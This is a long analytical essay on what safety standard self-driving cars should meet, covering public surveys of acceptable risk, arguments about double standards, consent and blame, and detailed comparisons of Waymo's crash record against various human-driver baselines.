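Wide use would justify some extra strictness even if nobody cared whether a person or a computer was driving. When researchers ask, many people accept less risk from a self-driving car than from a human driver, often several times less. A regulator could respond by lowering the required rate, the highest failure rate at which a system may operate, but some of the demand for safer machines comes from mistakes about risk, and some comes from grievances that a lower failure rate would do little to settle.

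### What people say they would accept

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, and concluded in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* that people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a press release on the study, calls this a convenience sample, meaning the participants were easy to reach rather than randomly selected.

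The researchers never asked how many times safer the cars should be. They gave half the respondents a questionnaire about human driving and the other half one about self-driving cars. Both listed death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and respondents marked each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The last two answers counted as acceptance. In each group, the share who accepted a death rate fell in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the rate rose:

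share accepting = a − b × log₁₀(death rate)

The researchers used the two lines to find the death rates that an equal share of each group would accept. The rate for self-driving cars was one-fifth to one-quarter of the rate for human drivers.

This method can turn a modest difference in attitude into a large multiple. Suppose each tenfold cut in deaths persuades another 20 of every 100 respondents to accept a car, and at any given death rate 13 fewer of every 100 accept self-driving cars than human-driven ones. To close that gap, deaths would have to fall by a factor of 10^(13/20), or about 4.5. Now suppose respondents find small probabilities hard to tell apart, so a tenfold cut persuades only 10 of every 100. Deaths would then have to fall by a factor of about 20 to close the same gap, although nobody is more hostile to self-driving cars. In *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents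 So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, an interview, Liu warned that the result came from a single survey and was "not conclusive".

The result did hold in a second country. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 people in South Korea the same kind of questions. For deaths, the Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers on average, compared with 4.7 times in the Chinese data. For injuries, the figures were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4 times respectively.

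The Tianjin survey also produced a much larger number. Half the respondents wanted the risk from self-driving cars to be about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk, a level the researchers called "broadly acceptable". Most of that hundredfold gap has nothing to do with machines:

| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
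| Rate that half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate that half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Half the Chinese respondents would accept self-driving cars only at 1/376 of the actual death rate. But half of those who answered about human driving would accept it only at about 1/90 of the actual rate, so respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about four times as safe as they wanted human driving to be. Interviewers approached people at places like bus stations and shopping malls, and most of them presumably travelled by road despite the actual risk. Liu and colleagues explain that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of driving. If so, a regulator can't assume that people will refuse to use something because its risk exceeds their stated limit.

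A further test by the same team supports their ratio less strongly than it seems to. They asked Korean students to rate how acceptable the risk of a taxi ride was, from 1 to 10. A taxi with an average human driver scored about 4.6, and an equally safe self-driving taxi scored 4.0. A separate group of 120 Koreans rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, and it also scored 4.6. The researchers count this match as support for their ratio, but an 80% cut in danger raised the average rating by only about 0.6 points. When ratings change so little, a taxi three or ten times as safe might also have matched the human driver.

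Americans want taxis to be much safer than the average driver, whether a person or a machine is driving. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a nationally representative sample what minimum level of safety they would require before taking a ride. Of the 1,745 people in the analysis, half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In a later online experiment with 1,925 people, respondents on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, 18 points above the midpoint, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%, another 11 points higher.

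In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) asked US drivers separately what it would take for them to feel reasonably safe riding in a self-driving car, to buy one, and to allow such cars on public roads. For each, most wanted a car safer than they believed themselves to be as drivers. The answer about public roads matters most to a regulator, because people who would never ride in a robotaxi may still be willing to let their neighbors use one.

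Liu and colleagues concede that their respondents had no chance to try a self-driving car. People in several cities now have that chance. Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026) puts robotaxi use at 500,000 trips a week, up from 50,000 two years earlier. This shows that the cars already meet some people's standard, but it is little evidence of what everyone else would accept. Riders seem to trust the cars more than non-riders, though that may be why they ride. The most useful survey would ask residents of San Francisco or Wuhan, including pedestrians, Liu's questions.

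### The charge of a double standard

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (July 2026), argues that people demand flawless machines while they accept deaths at human hands as the cost of daily travel. In his view this double standard kills, because it slows the spread of safer cars. He points out that Waymo's stalled cars made the local news on the night of San Francisco's power cut, although they had injured nobody. About 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, by his count, and those deaths did not make the news. (NHTSA's estimate for 2025 puts the daily toll nearer 100.)

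Bloom's *Death by AI* offers a good test for this kind of bias. Suppose taxis had always driven themselves, and somebody proposed replacing them with human drivers. In a city like San Francisco, the change would cause five more deaths a year. Hardly anyone would agree to it. Someone who would reject that change but also opposes replacing human drivers with self-driving taxis needs to explain what, apart from habit, makes the difference.

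Both arguments assume that the machines really are safer. Slotkin relies on Waymo's figures, which show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers have on the same roads. But Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that nobody has enough data yet to know anything about deaths. Some of what looks like prejudice may be doubt about the evidence. That doubt should fade as the cars drive more miles, but a real double standard would remain regardless of the data.

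Slotkin's main explanation for the double standard is the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to overrate themselves, which is easy to find among drivers. In the first survey by Shariff and colleagues, the median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, though respondents could not rate themselves worse than average. A second survey, of 896 people, allowed that answer, and the median respondent still claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. *A Major Roadblock for Autonomous Cars* (2024), an article on research by Julian De Freitas, Stuti Agarwal and colleagues, reports that about 77% of participants rated themselves above automated vehicles.

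Some people who think they drive more safely than average may be right. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, and everyone drove the same distance, the other nine-tenths would each have a crash rate 44% below the average. Most drivers can therefore be safer than average, though at most half can be safer than the median driver. A careful driver might be less safe in an automated car that was 10% safer than average, and would then have good reason to keep driving. That wouldn't justify keeping the car from everyone else.

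Overconfidence may also matter less than Slotkin thinks. In the online experiment, Shariff and colleagues told half the participants about the better-than-average effect before asking them anything. These participants rated themselves at about the 61st percentile, while the others rated themselves at about the 73rd. The informed participants also demanded less of human drivers, but about as much of self-driving cars as the others did. If people were simply comparing the car with an inflated view of themselves, a less inflated view should have lowered their standard for the car.

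News coverage is another likely source of bias. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues note that no other death received nearly as much attention as Elaine Herzberg's. Between October 2017 and April 2018, the share of Americans who told the American Automobile Association that they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73%. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites earlier research in which fear rose with the number of reported accidents. Fear could therefore grow even as the cars become safer, because a fleet that doubles its mileage and cuts its crash rate by a third will still have more crashes to report.

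Public concern about the novelty of machine errors deserves more weight. It makes sense to give a robotaxi's crash more attention than a drunk driver's, because it may reveal a fault that the whole fleet shares, while the drunk driver's crash reveals almost nothing about other drivers. But it is a mistake to keep counting the robotaxi's crash against the fleet after engineers have found and fixed the fault.

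People also react badly when something meant to protect them does harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which participants chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of being ineffective. The other had a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants were willing to take the first, even though it was nearly twice as likely to fail. A regulator who copied that choice would leave more people unprotected. Companies could provoke less of this reaction by promising less, since people would feel less betrayed by a robotaxi that had not been advertised as a lifesaver.

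### Objections to a car that never crashes

A preference can be legitimate even if it is unrelated to the number of deaths. One way to find such preferences is to imagine a self-driving car that never crashes. If an objection would apply just as strongly to that car, it doesn't justify requiring a lower failure rate.

Jobs are the clearest example. New York state senator Luis Sepulveda wants to require a human driver behind the wheel of every vehicle for hire. He told Reason that he could not support something that would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight. He also mentioned a Waymo car that had struck a child in California, but a car that never hit anyone would threaten the same jobs, and probably sooner. Slotkin is impatient with public fear, yet he accepts that worry about jobs "isn't a misperception" and that safety data can't address it.

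Sepulveda suggested that Waymo pay for the disruption, which his interviewer compared to a mafia pitch. But payment would address the complaint better than a stricter safety standard, which would give drivers a few more years of work and then nothing. A city may decide that the jobs are worth keeping even if more people die as a result. If so, its officials should defend that choice openly, because presenting job protection as a safety rule keeps the people who face the added risk from knowing about it.

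### Consent and control

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that people accept far more risk from activities they choose than from those others impose on them. A skier can stay at home, but someone who lives below a dam has little say in how well its owners maintain it. Starr also proposed judging new technologies by the risks society already accepts. Under this method, as Liu and colleagues explain, a new technology is acceptable if it is no riskier than existing ones with similar benefits. For self-driving cars, that means parity with human drivers. Starr's work therefore gives some support both to a stricter standard for machines and to an equal one.

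The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk separates riders from bystanders better than it separates computer drivers from human drivers. Shariff asked Science News what would happen when a self-driving car killed a four-year-old in the back of her mother's car. Neither would have agreed to that risk, but they never agreed to share the road with drunk or sleepy drivers either. If lack of consent justifies a stricter limit, it justifies one for everything that can kill a bystander, including human drivers.

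People who used to drive themselves do lose control when they switch to an automated car. But that loss can't easily explain the 11-point gap that Shariff and colleagues found, since their respondents would have been passengers whether a human or a machine drove. Perhaps passengers feel they have some control over a human driver because they can tell the driver to slow down. That would be a reason to give robotaxi passengers a way to stop the car.

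Bystanders have the strongest complaint against robotaxis if the cars put them in more danger and bring them no benefit. But Waymo's figures, as Slotkin gives them, show 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 84% fewer cyclist crashes than with human drivers, which would put pedestrians and cyclists among those who gain most. Many of them seem to expect to benefit. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favorably than drivers did.

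Another fleet might make streets safer for passengers but more dangerous for pedestrians, who could then fairly demand a separate limit on the risk to them. The natural limit is the risk that human drivers already impose. Someone who gains nothing from the fleet could reasonably ask for a little less risk than that, but the argument doesn't justify a limit four or ten times lower.

Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* who compares road testing with drug trials and argues that a company whose new cancer drug harmed patients could not excuse itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. This is a weak argument about death rates, because researchers judge a drug by whether patients who take it do better than patients who don't. (Slotkin uses drug trials to argue the opposite, since researchers also stop a trial early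 when the treatment works too well to withhold.) The comparison is a much stronger argument about consent, because patients agree to join a trial, while pedestrians can't choose whether to take part in road testing.

No company can ask every pedestrian for permission, so elected officials have to give or refuse it on their behalf. Some already are. The New Republic reports that a Washington, D.C. councilmember has introduced a bill to let robotaxis operate there, while New York's mayor let Waymo's testing permit expire. A lower failure rate can't replace such decisions, just as a surgeon's good record doesn't excuse operating without the patient's consent.

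### Someone to blame

Slotkin argues that people find a machine's error harder to forgive because they can only forgive someone who could have acted differently. When a person makes a fatal mistake, the victim's family knows whom to blame, but a robotaxi's mistake may involve a hundred engineers, none of whom did anything obviously wrong.

The gap in accountability between human drivers and robotaxi companies seems a weak reason to demand a lower failure rate from the machines. Fear of prosecution makes human drivers more careful, so if nobody at a robotaxi company has anything to fear, a regulator might compensate with a tighter limit on failures. But the limit would do little unless the company had a reason to obey it, and once regulators can punish the company for breaking it, the gap in accountability has mostly closed.

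Regulators can punish companies. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over and then, without detecting her underneath, dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled toward the curb. The company's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. According to Slotkin, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the chief executive resigned, Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and General Motors wound the company down. Regulators could hold Cruise to account only because they learned what had happened, so the case supports compulsory disclosure.

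People don't always judge the machine more harshly. Edmond Awad and colleagues published a contrary finding in *Nature Human Behaviour* under the title "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes". The death in Tempe fits this finding fairly well, since the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The finding is consistent with the surveys of acceptable risk, because people can be wary of a machine beforehand and still blame the nearest human afterwards. But a regulator who followed public blame would be too lenient with driver-assistance systems, because there is always a human driver to blame.

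For victims, compensation may matter more than blame. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to look for its own errors, tell patients about them and offer payment when it was at fault, instead of contesting every malpractice claim. According to Slotkin, a 2010 study found that new claims fell and lawsuits fell further. A robotaxi operator could do the same, or a legislature could make operators pay anyone their cars injure, even without proof of negligence. Such payments would also give operators a financial reason to prevent crashes.

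### When rejection costs lives

If people refuse to use self-driving cars, or elect politicians who ban them, the cars can't save lives. Liu and colleagues argue that approving cars only slightly safer than human drivers may backfire, because the crashes they still cause could put people off. Shariff and colleagues have a similar worry about releasing cars too early. The risk of public rejection is the best argument for letting public demand influence the required rate, because that risk exists even if the demand is irrational.

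The case for counting public demand depends on backlash, because low uptake alone isn't enough. If a regulator approved self-driving cars that were 10% safer than human drivers, and they took over 11% of driving (the share of Americans who said they would ride in one), they would save about 400 lives a year at 2025 rates. That is far fewer than the 3,700 that full uptake would save, but it is better than none, and the other 89% could keep driving themselves.

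Suppose the early crashes frighten people and delay a much better car. If the better car is 80% safer and would take over half of all driving, it would save about 14,700 lives a year. The first car would save about 2,000 lives over five years, and delaying the better car by seven weeks would lose about as many. So a regulator who expects even a short backlash has a reason to delay approving the first car, provided that a lower failure rate would prevent the backlash.

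In three past cases where machines lost public or official support, a lower average crash rate would not have helped much. China froze robotaxi licences after a stoppage with no reported injuries. Cruise lost its permits after it withheld information about a crash that another driver had started. Slotkin gives the example of the 1974 seat-belt interlock, a safety device that the public rejected. It stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The device worked, but a bag of groceries on the seat could set it off, and Congress outlawed it within a year.

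The reaction to Herzberg's death did follow a fatal failure, and a lower required rate would make such deaths rarer. *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* warns that laws supporting the cars may stall when crashes make pedestrians and cyclists feel less safe. But cars ten times safer than human drivers would still kill about ten people a day if they took over all US driving. If the public can't tolerate a single death from a machine, no achievable rate will satisfy it.

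Disclosure addresses the fear more directly. Slotkin points out that federal rules make operators report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports. He wants every operator to publish crashes per mile and by location, and regulators to check the figures against police and insurance records. He doesn't expect data to end the fear, but without it even people who aren't afraid can't tell whether an operator is safe or has just been lucky.

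Shariff and colleagues write that public attitudes "are, of course, not public policy". Liu and colleagues likewise say that they don't intend regulators to use their proposed risk levels immediately. A more useful survey would make people choose between packages, such as cars 50% safer than human drivers, with guaranteed compensation and published crash records, and cars 80% safer with neither. If most people chose the first, a regulator would know that much of the demand for safer machines was a demand for compensation and published records.

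## Choosing the human performance to compare with

A rule that self-driving cars must be as safe as human drivers, or four times as safe, sets no limit until someone specifies the failure rate of human drivers. This rate is the human baseline, and a regulator can choose from many. Waymo reports that in 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A baseline drawn from other drivers, roads or cars, or one that counted another kind of harm, would have given a different percentage.

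Suppose a car's failure rate is a fraction s below one baseline, and a second baseline is k times the first. Then

reduction against the second baseline = 1 − (1 − s)/k

If k is 0.7, a car that is 20% safer than the first baseline is 14% more dangerous than the second, but a car that is 82% safer than the first is still 74% safer than the second. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a mediocre system passes, though an excellent system will pass against almost any baseline.

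### Average, sober or professional drivers

Most comparisons use the average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that comparing a computer with this average may not show how it would do against a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including those who drive drunk, because it says it wants to measure its effect on the status quo. A robotaxi that takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk can prevent a real crash. But drunk driving is a crime, which is a reason to leave drunk drivers out of the comparison. A taxi firm that employed a few drunk drivers could not excuse itself by showing that its crash rate matched the city's average. British law uses the stricter standard of a "careful and competent" driver.

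Suppose drunk drivers cause 30% of injury crashes in 2% of the miles. Everyone else then causes 70% of the crashes in 98% of the miles, so k is 0.70/0.98, or 0.71. A car that is 20% safer than the average driver would be 12% more dangerous than a sober one, and Waymo's 82% reduction would fall to 75%. These shares are invented, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Waymo has the same problem with the model driver in its collision-avoidance tests, who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because it doesn't know how many miles they drive.

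Robotaxis mostly compete with taxis, so professional drivers are another natural baseline. Waymo says that no public data support this comparison across a wide range of harms, but two New York groups have tried it for their own city. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece attacking their report, gives the figures as 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo nationally and 2.15 for New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, which makes Waymo's rate 67% lower. Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly higher crash rates than New York drivers in general, and yellow-cab drivers had higher rates still.

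For crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, the order reverses. Waymo had three in 220 million miles and the New York fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion, so Waymo's rate was about 50% higher. Three crashes are too few to support a conclusion, and the report acknowledges that the two rates may be comparable. The New York figure is also suspiciously low. Compared with the police records behind Waymo's baseline, the city's hired drivers had about a sixth fewer injury crashes per mile but 96% fewer serious ones. New York's low speed limits may explain some of that gap, but differences in how the two sets of records count serious injuries probably explain more.

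### Roads and weather

Koopman and Widen use figures from Pennsylvania to show how much death rates depend on the road. The death rate per mile on the state's non-interstate highways is about five times the rate on the Pennsylvania Turnpike, the state's safest road. A self-driving car that used only the Turnpike and drove exactly as well as the people around it would look 80% safer than drivers on those other highways. That difference is as large as the safety margin that Liu and colleagues' respondents wanted from self-driving cars.

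An analyst can correct for this by weighting human failure rates according to where the automated cars drive:

baseline = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here h is the human death rate on one type of road, and w is the share of the automated fleet's miles on that type. Suppose the human rate is 1 death per hundred million miles on safe roads and 5 on dangerous ones, and people drive 80% of their miles on the dangerous roads. Their overall rate is 4.2. The human baseline for an automated fleet that drives only 20% of its miles on dangerous roads is 1.8. If the fleet's own rate is 2, that is 52% below the rate for the average driver but 11% above the rate for people who drive the same mix of roads.

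The same method works for weather and time of day, but only if somebody has counted human miles in each condition, and often nobody has. Waymo's source for human mileage gives only annual averages, so the company can't adjust for the hour, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The five cities for which it has published results also get very little snow. Waymo announced in July that it would soon begin driving without a human driver in Denver, where neither its own record nor its baseline is much use for judging how it will perform in winter.

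A regulator could avoid this work by demanding a very large margin, such as ten times safer, which would outweigh the smaller differences in conditions. Koopman and Widen object that cars would then have to be much safer than parity requires just to simplify the arithmetic.

### Better brakes and a worse driver

A new robotaxi has automatic emergency braking and other equipment that many older cars lack. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and automatic braking alone would cut that to 80. If a company then adds a computer driver that makes more mistakes than a person would in the same car, and the number rises to 90, it could truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than the average car, even though its robotaxis have 12.5% more crashes than they would with human drivers.

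Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the safety gained from better brakes offsets the worse driving. They describe it as a possible outcome for cars that a human must supervise, and cite Goodall's (2023) analysis of early adopters of one automation feature. After adjustment, Goodall estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the US fleet as a whole, which has fewer such safety devices.

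Whether the subsidy matters depends on the alternative. If robotaxis will replace ordinary cars, a city benefits because crashes fall from 100 to 90. A person buying a new car can get automatic braking without the self-driving software, and so should compare the automated car's 90 crashes with the 80 for a human driver with automatic braking. A government that could require automatic braking in every new car should make the same comparison.

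Waymo's safety advantage seems to depend little on the age of the human-driven cars it is compared with. The company cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 20% fewer injury claims than the average. A system that was 20% safer than the average car would therefore be no safer than the newer ones, but Waymo's advantage shrinks by only two percentage points.

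### Crashes, injuries and deaths

The table below gives crashes per million miles. The first row comes from a study covering 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The other rows are Waymo's figures to June 2026.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | 4.06 | 1.28 | −68% |
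| Any injury reported | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the vehicle itself | 1.06 | 0.05 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

Minor crashes are common, so they allow the earliest comparison between robotaxis and human drivers, but the two sets of records are hardest to match. Until 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even an undercarriage scraped on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. Deaths matter most and leave little doubt about what happened, but they are so rare that Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for them.

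Counting crashes in which an airbag opens is a useful compromise. Airbags open only in fairly violent crashes, whether or not anybody is in the seat, and no one has to judge how badly a person was hurt.

An analyst must also decide whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company knows only about its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile driven. Nationally, each police-recorded crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with human crashes per mile makes the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

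### Two checks on Waymo's record

Waymo builds its baseline for injury crashes from police records and official mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then divides the recorded crash rate by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes, based on a national estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

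The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,023 over the distance Waymo has driven. Its cars had about 182. Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and says that at least 841 people avoided injury, but that number depends on the estimate of unreported crashes. Without that estimate, the difference would be about 510 crashes. The table shows how the percentage would change with other baselines.

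| Comparison for injury crashes | Human rate | Waymo rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published baseline | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| No allowance for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts | 2.15 | 0.71 | 67% |
| Waymo in San Francisco, people in Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.67 | 66% |

The last row is a deliberately unfair comparison, but it shows how much location matters. Waymo's crash rates are similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56. Its reduction relative to human drivers is 90% in San Francisco but 71% in Phoenix, because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

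Removing the allowance for unreported crashes would also be unfair, because Waymo has to report injuries that people might not. IIHS addressed this mismatch by removing minor incidents from the robotaxis' record instead. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers read the companies' crash reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag opened, but not if someone only complained of pain and then left. They judged 22% of 736 crashes on public roads to be serious enough, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, and IIHS's own figure for the reduction is 68%.

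Chance alone leaves a range of about 60% to 76% around that figure. The researchers' judgement about which Waymo crashes to count is a larger source of doubt. If they had wrongly discarded as many serious crashes as they kept, the reduction would fall to 37%. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because they counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, while the human figures include only crashes that people did report. If the true human rate were twice the recorded one, the reduction would be 84%.

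The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists as another limitation that Waymo did not use freeways during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so leaving them out of the human figures too would probably increase Waymo's advantage. If freeways carried 40% of the human miles, the human rate on other roads would be 5.3, and Waymo's reduction would rise to 76%.

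IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%, although they corrected the records differently. The results for single cities agree less well. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. That seems plausible, since Waymo's injury figures are better there than in Phoenix, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the overall 68%.

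### The critics and their answer

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected the doubts of several independent researchers in January, and The Argument published a reply. In September Koopman wrote a guide to the limitations of robotaxi safety claims, which the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) summarizes. The critics are right about several gaps in the evidence, but few are large enough to cancel a reduction of about 80%.

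Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and did not have the raw data. The Argument replied that anyone can download Waymo's crash data. It also quoted Timothy Lee, a journalist who reviews the data, as seeing "nothing obvious" missing from the crash statistics. Lee agreed that outside analysis would be more credible. IIHS has since done such an analysis, but it still had to get the mileage from Waymo.

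Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The Argument answered that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average. Waymo's baseline shows that this is true of injuries, but it may not be true of deaths, because slow crashes kill fewer people. According to Jacobs, half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's adjustment for neighborhoods probably removes only some of the advantage of driving on slower streets.

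Koopman pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's cars in California are empty for about half their miles. He expects robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, because they carry half a person on average while an ordinary taxi carries one and a half, including the driver. Even if only people inside the robotaxi were ever hurt, correcting for this would shrink an 82% reduction to about 46%. But many of the injured are pedestrians or people in other cars, and the airbag figures, which don't depend on passengers, show the same 82%. The Argument is right that empty cars can't explain most of the gap.

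Koopman's guide also questions human baselines from the pandemic years, when driving was unusually deadly. The US death rate per mile fell by about 20% between 2021 and 2025. If the crash rate had fallen as much, IIHS's 68% figure would drop to about 61% in a comparison with 2025 drivers.

The dispute over deaths arose from the counting problem described above. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 63.5 million. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, compared this with the roughly 80 million miles that Americans drive per death, which made Waymo look worse. The Argument objected that he had compared a count of vehicles in fatal crashes with a count of deaths. It calculated that human-driven vehicles are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, which makes Waymo slightly safer. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the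 crash. One of Waymo's crashes involved three vehicles and the other seven, so Waymo's share is less than half a death, or one death per 270 million miles or so.

Depending on the method, the same two crashes therefore make Waymo look 26% more dangerous than human drivers, 12% safer or 70% safer. The Argument adds that it is unclear whether the Waymo car contributed to the death in either crash. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed him. But anyone who excludes crashes that a robotaxi didn't cause would have to exclude the same kind of crash for human drivers. With only two crashes, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from one crash in 18 million miles to one in about 520 million.

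Both sides accept that data on deaths can't settle the matter yet, and The New Republic quotes Koopman as saying that doing so will take a billion miles. They disagree about whether injuries are good enough evidence in the meantime. Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes may be deadlier than they look because passengers won't wear seat belts. But for Waymo to match the human death rate, its serious crashes would have to be about 19 times as likely to kill as those of human drivers. Waymo has had only three serious crashes, so the 95% reduction in such crashes is uncertain, but the factor would still be between six and seven at the unfavorable end of the 95% confidence interval. Waymo's cars are probably less likely than human drivers to kill, but their record does not prove it.

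The critics' strongest points are about future software. Koopman told Zipper that nobody can know whether the next version will be far worse, and proposed that companies start counting miles from zero again after major updates. Waymo replies that splitting its miles by version would leave too few per version to draw a firm conclusion. That is a fair reason to pool the miles when judging past performance. A long run of good versions is also some evidence that the company tests its software well, but it doesn't guarantee that the next version will be good.

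Missy Cummings argues that a company can't call its self-driving cars safe without disclosing how much help they get from remote staff. This hardly matters when comparing past crashes, because the remote staff are part of the service being compared. But it would matter a great deal if the fleet grew faster than the staff, because less help would be available per car.

This evidence covers only Waymo. The Argument criticizes Zipper for switching between "robotaxis" and Waymo, as if other companies' records could show whether Waymo is safe. The same objection applies to anyone who uses Waymo's figures to vouch for its rivals, which don't publish their miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for judging the companies' claims.

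### Hot spots and shifted risk

Koopman asks readers to imagine that every car in the United States becomes automated tomorrow and deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children in marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Koopman thinks the public would not celebrate the 30,000 lives saved, and would be right not to.

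His example combines two problems. The first is a risk hot spot, a pattern of failures with something in common. A hot spot suggests a defect that engineers could fix, which makes each further death harder to excuse. The second is risk transfer. The cars would kill more schoolchildren than human drivers do, while nearly everybody else would be safer.

Risk can shift from one group to another even when no one breaks the law. In another of Koopman's examples, wealthy passengers face no risk in their robotaxis while pedestrians' risk triples. If pedestrians account for 20 of every 100 deaths today, their deaths would rise to 60 and the other 80 would disappear, so the total would fall by 40%. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve the fleet. A 2020 European Commission report, which Koopman and Widen cite, instead recommends that no category of road user should face more harm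 than before.

Waymo's injury figures show no sign of such a shift. Its cars were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians (93 expected from human drivers), 9 with cyclists (65 expected) and 8 with motorcyclists (43 expected). But 7 pedestrian crashes are too few to analyse separately for children, old people and wheelchair users, so a higher risk to one small group could easily go unnoticed.

The known hot spots came to light through recalls and complaints. Cummings suspected that a flawed update caused Waymo's December 2025 recall over stopped school buses, and Waymo declined to address the suggestion directly. Waymo also issued a recall over flooded streets and, The New Republic reports, suspended service in San Antonio in 2026 after a car was swept onto a flooded road. There were 55 reports of robot cars getting in the way of San Francisco's firefighters, and a Waymo drove through a police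 scene where officers had their guns drawn.

Smart Cities Dive suggests that news of such incidents may be overshadowing the cars' better record on crashes. The Argument asks how often the incidents happen compared with the dangerous things that people do and robotaxis don't, and notes that human drivers go into floodwater too. A count of incidents isn't enough to answer that. To find out whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more often than people do, we would also need to know how many stopped buses each group encounters.

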